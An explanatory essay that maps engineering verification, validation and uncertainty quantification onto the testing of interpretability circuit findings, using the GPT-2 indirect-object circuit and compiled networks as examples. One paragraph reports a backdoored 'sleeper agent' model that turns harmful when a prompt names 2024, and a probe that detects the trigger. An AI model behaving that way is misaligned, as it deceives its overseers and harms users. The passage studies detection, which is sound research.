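# What verification and validation in engineering simulation could teach interpretability research about evidence

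## How engineers test simulations and how researchers test circuits

Engineers use verification and validation to decide how far to rely on a computer simulation. They verify a simulation by checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real system. They keep the two checks separate because a simulation can fail either one, and because they often simulate systems that nobody can fully test, such as a nuclear reactor in an accident or an underground store of nuclear waste.

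Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A typical finding is that a handful of the network's components carry out some task. Such a finding can fail in several ways. The analysis software may have a bug, or a numerical approximation may be too rough. The account may be wrong about the network, or right for the prompts the researchers tried but wrong for others. Researchers have tests for several of these failures but no common scheme. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge. Engineers have been working on such a scheme for simulations for more than 25 years, and interpretability researchers can use it to ask which kinds of evidence a finding supplies and which it lacks.

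### One wing, four checks

Suppose an engineer wants to know how far an aircraft wing will bend under a steady load. Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), written by two staff members of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), uses this example. The equation and numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the article.

The engineer starts with a conceptual model, deciding which features of the wing to keep. The wing becomes a tapered beam, fixed at the fuselage and free at the tip, and the engineer leaves out the rivets and fuel lines. The mathematical model is the set of equations that govern such a beam. In the simplest beam theory, the deflection *w* obeys (*EI w*″)″ = *q*, where *q* is the load per unit of length, *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on the shape of the cross-section. At the fuselage, the deflection and the slope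 are zero. The computational model puts these equations in a form that a computer can handle, with the beam divided into, say, 40 short segments. The engineer runs the code and gets a tip deflection of 39.8 cm. If the decision depends on the tip deflection, that is the quantity of interest.

That figure could be wrong for several reasons, and engineers have a separate activity for each.

*Code verification* tests whether software correctly implements its intended mathematics. The engineer gives the code a problem with an exact answer. For a beam of constant cross-section under an even load, the tip deflection is *qL*⁴/8*EI*, where *L* is the length. If the code settles on a different value, it has a bug. The test doesn't require a wing. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, also include ordinary software quality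 control in code verification. They insist that the numerical part is empirical. A proof on paper that the algorithm works is not enough, because the code itself has to show the behaviour the proof predicts.

*Solution verification* means estimating the numerical error in a particular computed result. The tapered wing has no convenient exact answer, so the engineer repeats the calculation at another resolution. With 20 segments the code gives 39.2 cm, and with 40 it gives 39.8 cm. If halving the segment length cuts the error to a quarter, the 0.6 cm difference is three quarters of the coarser run's error, so that error was 0.8 cm and the finer run's is 0.2 cm. Oberkampf and his co-authors also include checking for human mistakes, such as a wrong entry in an input file, which even careful people make in an analysis with hundreds of materials and thousands of welds.

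*Validation* means measuring how closely a model's results match observations of the real system. The engineer hangs weights on a real wing and measures a deflection of 43 cm. The simulation's predicted deflection is 3.2 cm smaller, and numerical error explains only 0.2 cm of that. If the code has passed its tests, the other 3 cm must come from the equations, the input values or the measurement.

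*Uncertainty quantification* is estimating the total uncertainty of a prediction under the conditions of intended use. In flight, the load may be 50% higher than in the test. The stiffness of the metal varies from batch to batch, nobody knows the load exactly, and the model has already made one inaccurate prediction. The beam equations alone give about 60 cm, but a forecast that accounts for these uncertainties might be "between 58 and 70 cm".

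### Where the vocabulary comes from

Software engineers already had definitions of verification and validation, which they still use. A product is verified when it meets its specified requirements, and validated when it does its job in its intended environment. Oberkampf and his co-authors report that these definitions proved of little use for simulation, so the US Department of Defense and the engineering societies wrote their own. *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016) identifies the first engineering standards document on the subject as the *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). AIAA called it a "guide" because it considered too many issues unresolved for a standard. ASME formed its own committee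 in 2001, which approved its first guide, for solid mechanics, in July 2006, according to the committee chair's *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006). The committee added "uncertainty quantification" to its name in 2021. Different industries were still using the terms inconsistently, and at the end of 2022 ASME issued a standard for the terms alone, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), with a new edition due in 2027.

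### Why validation comes second

Engineers validate a model to test its equations. But they need code to solve those equations, so they can only compare experimental results with the code's output. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, this comparison tests the equations only if the algorithms are reliable, the program is correct, nobody has made a procedural mistake, and the numerical error is small. Code verification and solution verification provide the evidence for those assumptions.

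Without them, two errors in the wing simulation could cancel and go unnoticed. Simple beam theory leaves out shear, the sliding of one layer of material over another, so it predicts too little bending. Suppose this accounts for the missing 3 cm, and a bug in the code happens to inflate the deflection by the same amount. The simulation now agrees with the test almost perfectly, and the engineer concludes that the beam equations describe the wing. On a shorter, thicker wing, where shear matters more, the two errors no longer cancel, and the simulation fails for no apparent reason.

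Verification does not depend on validation in the same way. A code can solve its equations correctly even if they describe nothing real, so verification, as AIAA uses the term, makes no claim about the real world. The scoring scheme named in the Oberkampf report's title reflects this asymmetry, since a simulation project cannot score high on validation while its verification scores are low.

### Three things that people call validation

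The Department of Defense uses "validated model" broadly, to cover a measurement of the model's accuracy, the use of the model across some intended range of conditions, and a judgement that the accuracy is sufficient for the purpose. Oberkampf and colleagues argue for treating these three separately.

Measured accuracy, here the 3.2 cm, describes a comparison that someone has already made at a known load with a known instrument. In practice, both sides of the comparison are usually distributions rather than single numbers, so engineers need a statistical measure of the mismatch.

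A prediction applies a model to conditions in which nobody has compared it with observations. A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have made that comparison, and its application domain is the range in which they intend to use it. Where the application domain extends beyond the validation domain, they have to interpolate or extrapolate, which adds uncertainty that agreement inside the validation domain can't remove. AIAA calls verification and validation "historical statements". They are reproducible evidence of what a model has achieved on particular problems, and they do not directly support any claim about the accuracy of its predictions.

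Adequacy means that the error is small enough for the intended use. A forecast of 58 to 70 cm may be good enough for choosing between two spar designs but useless for checking that the flaps will not jam when the wing flexes. A simulation is adequate if its estimated error is below the allowed maximum. If it isn't, engineers can narrow the intended use until it is.

Oberkampf and his co-authors use "validation" only for measured accuracy. They call the estimate for new conditions uncertainty quantification, and they leave adequacy out of the assessment of a simulation's predictive capability. They concede that adequacy may be what the decision-maker cares about most, but argue that accuracy requirements change with the decision-maker's tolerance for risk, the consequences of a part failing, budgets and schedules. If "validated" includes "good enough", a model can lose its validation because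 a manager has become more cautious, even though the evidence hasn't changed. That seems right, and the same confusion is easy to fall into with interpretability, where "we understand this circuit" may mean that an explanation fitted some tests, that it will hold on new inputs, or that somebody can safely rely on it.

AIAA and ASME also disagree with the Department of Defense about what to compare a model with. They accept only experimental data, while the Department also accepts the output of other codes and expert opinion.

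### How researchers take a network apart

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. If a proposal fails, they revise it or choose different parts.

Most of this work is on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer handles text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results to it. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the input's initial representation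 and everything the components have added so far, so researchers can remove a single contribution and see what changes.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. A well-known circuit completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a language model tends to predict C. In a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, one head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of C contains the information that B preceded it. At the second B, another head, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the score of the token there, C.

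Researchers test an account like this by intervening on the network. In *ablation*, they remove a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with zero or with its average value. In *activation patching*, they replace a component's internal values with those from another input and see how the output changes. For example, they might run the same network on A D C A B, where the final B has not appeared before, record what the first head writes, and insert those values into a run on the original sequence. If the account is right, the trace at C will indicate that D came before it, the induction head will find no match, and the score for C will drop. The component's effect is *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is some measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the score of C and that of another token.

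These interventions support two claims. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers leave the circuit alone and replace the values everywhere else. From here on, *faithfulness* means how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full network's behaviour, so it measures degrees of sufficiency. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only when it is both necessary and sufficient. They report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. Part of the difficulty is redundancy. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so removing a component that contributes to the output can have no visible effect.

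Heads and MLPs may also not be the right parts to study. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads do too. One response is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite the target network's internal values as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁. The first term is the squared difference between the original values *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalises the total size of the dictionary entries' activations *z*, so that most of them stay at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give it a label, such as "financial institution". The reconstruction is never exact, but some methods replace the MLPs with sparse approximations of this general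 kind. They then trace circuits through the resulting *replacement model*, which approximates the target network but is easier to interpret.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal values. For example, it might use the values at one layer to predict whether a word is a noun. High accuracy shows that the values contain this information, but it doesn't show that later layers use it. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, which researchers can check for by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much of its accuracy remains.

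A probe is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. A simple linear probe separated the triggered cases from the others with a score above 99%, on a scale where 50% is chance. The probe is excellent for detecting when the backdoor is triggered, but it explains almost nothing about how the backdoor works. Engineers would call the same evidence adequate for the first use and inadequate for the second.

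### Matching the two fields

The comparison needs a fixed correspondence. The one below is an analogy proposed here, not one borrowed from either field.

| In engineering | In interpretability | In the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| Physical system | Target network: the trained network that researchers want to explain | The wing; the two-layer transformer |
| Mathematical model | Explanation: the account of how the network computes something | The beam equations; "one head leaves a trace, another looks it up" |
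| Simulation code | Method: the procedure and software that produce or test an explanation | The beam solver; the patching software |

The network corresponds to the wing in this comparison, even though it is software, because nobody designed its internal workings. Training produced them, and they don't depend on how anyone describes them, just as a physical system doesn't depend on the equations used to model it.

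With the roles fixed, the four activities carry over. Code verification checks that the patching software changes the values it is supposed to change, or that a circuit-finding program recovers a mechanism the researchers already know. Solution verification concerns the error in one particular output. For example, edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every connection in a network from two forward passes and one backward pass, by treating the network as if it responded linearly. The difference between this estimate and the effect of actually patching a connection is numerical error, like the 0.2 cm, rather than a bug or a mistaken explanation. Validation compares what an explanation implies with what the target network does, including under intervention. Uncertainty quantification would estimate how wrong the explanation might be on the inputs it is intended to be used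 for.

The analogy between engineering simulation and interpretability is weakest in the method of testing. An engineer runs the simulation on a computer and measures the real object with separate instruments, so a bug in the beam solver cannot alter the reading on a strain gauge. A researcher who patches activations is calculating and experimenting at once, often with a single software library, so one bug can distort both the explanation and the test of it. Code verification is therefore, if anything, more important in interpretability than in engineering.

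One could instead treat the trained network as the simulation under test. This suits a network that engineers have trained to predict airflow in place of a conventional solver, and ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists a subcommittee on machine learning. Validation would then mean comparing the network's outputs with the world, whereas here it means comparing an explanation with the network. An explanation can be correct even when the network's output is wrong. For example, a researcher may have an entirely correct account of how a language model arrives at the answer that Lyon is the capital of France.

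Engineers use "model" to mean a conceptual, mathematical or computational description of a system, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean the trained network, which here is the system being described. "Validating the model" therefore refers to the description in one field and the system in the other, so it is safer to call the description the "explanation" and the system the "target network".

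Some interpretability researchers also use "verification" differently from engineers. Barez and his co-authors discuss necessity and sufficiency under the heading "Causal Verification", where they describe intervening on a network to see whether a proposed circuit is responsible for its behaviour. An engineer would call those tests validation, because they compare an account of the network with the network itself. Sharkey and colleagues are closer to engineering usage when they call their last step "validation of descriptions". A paper that reports a "verified" circuit may therefore contain no verification in the engineer's sense, so readers have to check what the researchers compared.

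## The claims inside one circuit finding

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. This single finding contains at least half a dozen claims, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### Finding the other name

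Most people would finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects.

A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average of this logit difference, which engineers would call the quantity of interest, was 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

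The network looks less impressive on other measures. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task as a testbed, reports that the network was 79.7% accurate by the paper's own scoring.

The explanation is a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues assign these steps to 26 heads in seven groups.

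| Group | Heads | Role in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repeat by using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
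| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a variant of activation patching called path patching. They replaced one head's signal along one route, such as directly to the output, with that head's signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, that route mattered. After finding the name movers this way, they looked for the heads that influence them, and so on.

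*Interpretability in the Wild* reports finding the backup heads by accident. To check for missed name movers, the researchers disabled all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They also speculate that the negative heads help the network hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

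### Three tests and a prediction

To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average. The average came from sentences with the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". This preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name is repeated. They left all the MLPs in place, so the circuit is 26 heads plus every MLP in the network. The MLPs are a large addition, because knocking out every one after the first layer left the network unable to do the task at all.

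Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference for the circuit and *F*(*M*) the average for the full network. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

*Faithfulness* requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the network's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the network to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the gap |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small. If the network has a backup route that the circuit lacks, removing the heads it backs up will harm the circuit more than the network. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole groups. A greedy search, which added heads to *K* one at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of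 up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what those sets had in common.

*Minimality* requires every head to be needed. A head passed the test if removing some set of other heads made that head matter. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the larger circuit, and its score was within 0.1 of the full network's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Faithfulness therefore gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit, but completeness does, because the smaller circuit did clearly worse on random sets and whole groups of heads. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

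Finally, they used the explanation to make a prediction. If the network rules out John because his name is repeated, repeating Mary's name should make it choose "John" more often. They put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The network preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. Of their tests, this one is the most like checking a model of a wing against a load that nobody used to build the model. But from the circuit they could predict only the direction of the effect, and they had to measure its size. They also concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

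### Sorting the claims

Wang and colleagues did not use the engineers' categories. The sorting below is proposed here, and its last column covers only their original evidence.

| Claim | Kind of evidence needed | What Wang and colleagues offered |
|---|---|---|
| The patching software changes the values it should and no others | Code verification | Public code, but the three criteria test the circuit, not the software |
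| The averages and searches behind the scores are accurate enough | Solution verification | Three ways of sampling sets of heads, with no guarantee of finding the worst |
| The circuit reproduces the network's behaviour | Validation | 87% of the logit difference, but gaps of up to 3.09 under the greedy search |
| Each group of heads does the job its name describes | Validation of the parts | Separate experiments on each group, some of them unfinished for lack of time |
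| The result holds within a stated error for the intended range of sentences | Uncertainty quantification | A faithfulness score with no error range, and one set of altered passages |
| This is the algorithm that GPT-2 small uses | None of the four | The claims above, taken together |
| Backup heads come from dropout, and negative heads are for hedging | None of the four | Speculation, labelled as such |

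The claim "this is the algorithm" fits no category in verification and validation, because validation compares an explanation's consequences with observations, and another explanation might have the same consequences. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a search shows that a circuit with the right effect exists, but that showing there is no other takes further evidence. This is a practical concern. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of one mechanism. Engineers can usually ignore this problem, because they can predict a wing's deflection to within 2 cm without claiming that the wing is solving the beam equation. Interpretability researchers, however, are often trying to establish that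 a model uses a particular algorithm.

The claims about dropout and hedging are about why training produced these heads, and no test on the finished network can settle that. To test the dropout claim, researchers could train similar networks without dropout and see whether backup heads still appear.

### What happens to the 87%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the circuit's faithfulness while varying the details of the ablation. They identified six choices a researcher has to make, including what to remove, what to replace it with, and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

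The scores depend heavily on these choices. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the scores rose substantially. At the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the full network does. The circuit therefore misrepresents the network, as it would with a low score. Miller and colleagues find this troubling because that version of the test best represents the original hypothesis. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Replacing averages with values from a single three-name sentence also lowered them, although that difference was not statistically significant for connections.

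Even the order of the arithmetic affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, which gives a faithfulness of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they took percentages first.

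Scores also varied widely between sentences. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores, reached about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the network on average partly because its overshoots and shortfalls offset each other.

An engineer would treat these as separate problems. Wang and colleagues computed each average from only about seven sentences per template, and when Miller and colleagues used more sentences, faithfulness kept rising. That looks like the error from a coarse mesh. The remedy is to enlarge the sample until the score settles, then report the remaining numerical error. More computing won't make whole-head and single-connection ablation agree, because they measure different things. Similarly, a wing bends differently under a weight at its tip than under the same weight spread along its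 length, and neither result is a mistake.

Miller and colleagues similarly argue that the ablation helps to define the task. If researchers replace outputs with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever determines that a name should come next. If they use averages over similar sentences, the averages already supply that information. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program for computing the proportion of x's so far in a sequence. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping in values from another input changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary. Using zeros erases the positions, which makes the connection essential, and both results are correct for the ablation used.

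On this reading, the 87% figure still holds, but it measures only the share of the preference for "Mary" over "John" that remains when each head outside the circuit outputs its average over a small sample of three-name sentences.

### Testing the circuit against random ones

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what a poor circuit would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by defining what an ideal circuit would do and using three strict tests to compare six published circuits with that ideal.

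- *Equivalence*: on a random sentence, the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to score higher. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's performance.
- *Minimality*: no connection should be superfluous. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, measured how much it mattered to remove a connection from one of those, and used the results as a baseline for the circuit's own connections.

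The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, as did another GPT-2 small circuit, which chooses a year later than a given one. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the tests for independence and minimality. Two circuits in compiled transformers, where the right answer is known in advance, passed all three tests, which is some evidence that the tests work.

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still match the network closely, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the network but not by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the network on every sentence would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass. Engineers validating a simulation want to know the size of the mismatch, so the spread that Miller and colleagues measured is more informative to them.

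Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This minimality result doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head was needed, because the two tests were different. Shi and colleagues tested connections in the otherwise intact circuit. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and asked only whether each one would matter after some set of other heads was removed, since a backup head could not pass any other way.

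Shi and colleagues also ran two easier tests. The circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random ones contained 90% of the network's connections, and knocking it out did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. So Wang and colleagues had clearly found something real. However, knocking out the circuit also did more damage than knocking out the entire network when the replacement values came from altered sentences, though not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

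They acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real problems. A circuit passes these tests when no problem is found, so a pass could just mean that the test was too weak.

### What circuit studies report now

Those re-examinations date from 2024, and methods have changed since. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe benchmarks that compare circuit-finding methods by combining faithfulness scores across many tasks. Researchers have also proposed scores that stay between 0 and 1, which avoids results in the tens of thousands of per cent. Some now look for a separate circuit for each prompt instead of relying on an average over a whole dataset.

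Reporting is still uneven. Barez and colleagues criticise results on hand-picked examples, missing baselines, and unpublished failures. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually summarise an intervention experiment with a single number, and proposes reporting confidence intervals, using this circuit as one test case.

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report on five dimensions. Most of these correspond to something engineers would recognise, although Barez and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves.

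*Attribution faithfulness* compares a method's estimate of each component's effect with the effect measured by intervening. One suggested metric, the average size of the discrepancy, is close to solution verification. *Completeness* and *causal validity* belong to validation. Completeness here means how much of the behaviour the components account for, which isn't what Wang and colleagues meant by the word. Causal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and whether the components affect other behaviours. Its sufficiency score is the same kind of ratio as the 87%, but Barez and colleagues want researchers to report it beside the scores of random sets of components of the same size. *Stability* is whether a finding survives new random seeds, different settings and paraphrased prompts, so testing it would supply some of what uncertainty quantification needs. *Human interpretability* includes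 whether people predict the network's behaviour better with the explanation than without it, which none of the four engineering activities covers.

Code verification is missing from the list, so a researcher could report all five dimensions without checking the software on a problem with a known answer. Barez and colleagues present the framework as a starting point. They admit that its pass marks may have no theoretical basis and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies.

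### How often claims outrun methods

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers claim more than their methods can show. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, and placed each claim and the method behind it on a three-step ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest step is association (a probe can read some property from the network's internal values), the middle step is intervention (changing a component changes the output), and the highest is the counterfactual (for this particular prompt, the output would have been different if the component had been different). Joshi and colleagues also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on the highest step.

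They classified claims by their wording. "Correlates with" counts as an associational claim, "mediates" as an interventional one, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Activation patching provides interventional evidence, so a paper that patches some heads and reports that they "perform" the task makes a counterfactual claim, one level stronger than its method supports.

By this measure, 53.5% of the claims were stronger than their methods supported, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Most of these were one step too strong, but 12.4% of all claims were two steps too strong. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement. The average rate among the 16 papers on circuit discovery was 64%.

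Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original assessments with some human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus, independently rated every claim from the same instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had set a target of 0.6 in advance, and the raters met it for the strength of the methods (0.66) but not for the strength of the claims (0.56). The share of claims rated too strong ran from 34% for one model to 66% for another. Opus flagged only 42% in the second round. Joshi and colleagues prefer a range of 47–54%, which depends on how conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are treated, but the disagreement between raters suggests a wider one.

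The wording rule is also debatable. "The circuit" may only mean "the circuit we found", and a claim hedged with "may" received the same rating as a flat assertion. Joshi and colleagues' instructions to raters put "encodes" on the highest step, but their checklist for researchers, in the same paper, puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. They say that the audit measures how readers could misread a claim, and that it should not be cited as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. That seems right, since the audit is decent evidence that the field's vocabulary is loose but weak evidence for any particular rate of overclaiming.

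It also doesn't check some of the claims in the table above. The ladder compares the wording of a claim with the type of experiment, but not whether the experiment worked. "Ablating these heads lowers the logit difference" would pass the audit even if a bug had made the software ablate the wrong heads.

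## Testing methods on problems with known answers

If a bug made the patching software ablate the wrong heads in GPT-2, the results might still look reasonable, because nobody knows what the right results should be. Engineers have the same difficulty with complicated simulations, so they first run the code on a problem whose answer they know. Interpretability researchers have started to do this too, using networks they built to contain a particular circuit. They also test methods on networks that have learned nothing, to see whether a method finds something anyway.

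### Choosing the answer first

The formula *qL*⁴/8*EI* gives a known answer for a beam of constant cross-section. But a code could reproduce it perfectly and still mishandle the taper of a real wing, and most tapered wings have no convenient formula. In the method of manufactured solutions, engineers choose the answer first and then work out which problem it solves. For the tapered wing, an engineer picks a smooth curve *w* that meets the conditions at both ends, puts it into (*EI w*″)″ and differentiates. The result is the load that would bend the wing into that curve. The load doesn't have to be realistic, because the engineer is testing the code and not the wing. Oberkampf and colleagues rank manufactured solutions as the most accurate of four kinds of benchmark, ahead of exact formulas for existing problems and two kinds of numerical solution.

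We can show the whole procedure with a simpler equation, −*u*″ = *f* on the interval from 0 to 1, with *u* = 0 at both ends. It describes, for example, the shape of a stretched string under a sideways load *f*.

1. Choose an answer, say *u*(*x*) = sin(π*x*). It is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle.
2. Derive the problem. Differentiating twice gives *u*″ = −π² sin(π*x*), so the load must be *f*(*x*) = π² sin(π*x*).
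3. Run the code with this load. A simple code places grid points a distance *h* apart and replaces the second derivative with a central difference, so that at each point (−*u*ᵢ₋₁ + 2*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₊₁)/*h*² = *f*(*x*ᵢ). With *h* = 1/8, the computed value at the midpoint is 1.01295.
4. Halve the spacing and run it again. With *h* = 1/16, the value is 1.00322, so the error has fallen from 0.01295 to 0.00322.
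5. Compare the fall with the theory. The error of a central difference is proportional to *h*² when *h* is small, so halving *h* should divide the error by four. The observed order of accuracy is log₂(0.01295/0.00322), or about 2.01, against a theoretical 2.

The difference equations in this example have their own exact solution, the sine curve multiplied by [(π*h*/2)/sin(π*h*/2)]², so anyone can check the code's output by hand. At *h* = 1/32 the formula gives an observed order of 2.002, so the order is converging to 2, as it should.

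The two invented bugs in the table show why engineers check the rate even when the error is already small. In the first, a mistyped constant makes the left-hand side of the equation 1% too large. In the second, the code reads the load from one grid point too far to the left.

| Spacing | Correct code, midpoint | Mistyped constant, midpoint | Misplaced load, midpoint | Misplaced load, *x* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
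| 1/8 | +0.0130 | +0.0029 | −0.0642 | −0.1256 |
| 1/16 | +0.0032 | −0.0067 | −0.0161 | −0.0519 |
| 1/32 | +0.0008 | −0.0091 | −0.0040 | −0.0232 |

On the coarsest grid, the code with the mistyped constant is more accurate than the correct code, because the error from the bug and the numerical error partly cancel. On finer grids the numerical error shrinks but the error from the bug remains, so the total error settles near −0.0099 instead of zero.

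The misplaced load is harder to spot. At the midpoint its error still falls by a factor of four each time, as the theory requires, because the sine curve is symmetrical and the largest part of the error cancels there. At *x* = 1/4 the observed order is 1.28 and then 1.16, approaching 1. An engineer who checked only the midpoint would pass a faulty code. It is safer to check the error at every grid point, or to choose an answer that isn't symmetrical.

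The method also works for equations that nobody can solve directly. If the equation is −*u*″ + *u*³ = *f*, the same choice of *u* gives *f* = π² sin(π*x*) + sin³(π*x*), and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The method doesn't give the numerical error for the real wing, which engineers have to estimate without an exact answer.

### Networks compiled from programs

Interpretability researchers can create a problem with a known answer by writing a program and turning it into a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that change the value at each position separately into MLPs, and operations that select certain positions and average their values into attention heads.

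One of Tracr's examples is a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of x's so far in a sequence. Tracr builds a graph of the program, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head from a hand-built library. It then assigns these to layers, gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, and writes out the weights. The resulting residual stream has 14 numbers, of which twelve represent the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the answer. For the sequence x a c x, the recorded values are 1, 0, 0, 1, and a head averages the values up to each token to give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

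A compiled network could serve as something close to a manufactured solution for patching software. The following test is a suggestion, not an established practice. A tester would run the network on x a c x, but replace the output of the MLP that detects x's, at the first token only, with its output from a run on a a c x. The record would become 0, 0, 0, 1, so the network's answers should change to 0, 0, 0, 1/4, apart from a small numerical error. If the software patched the second token by mistake, the answers would not change, because the second token is an a in both sequences.

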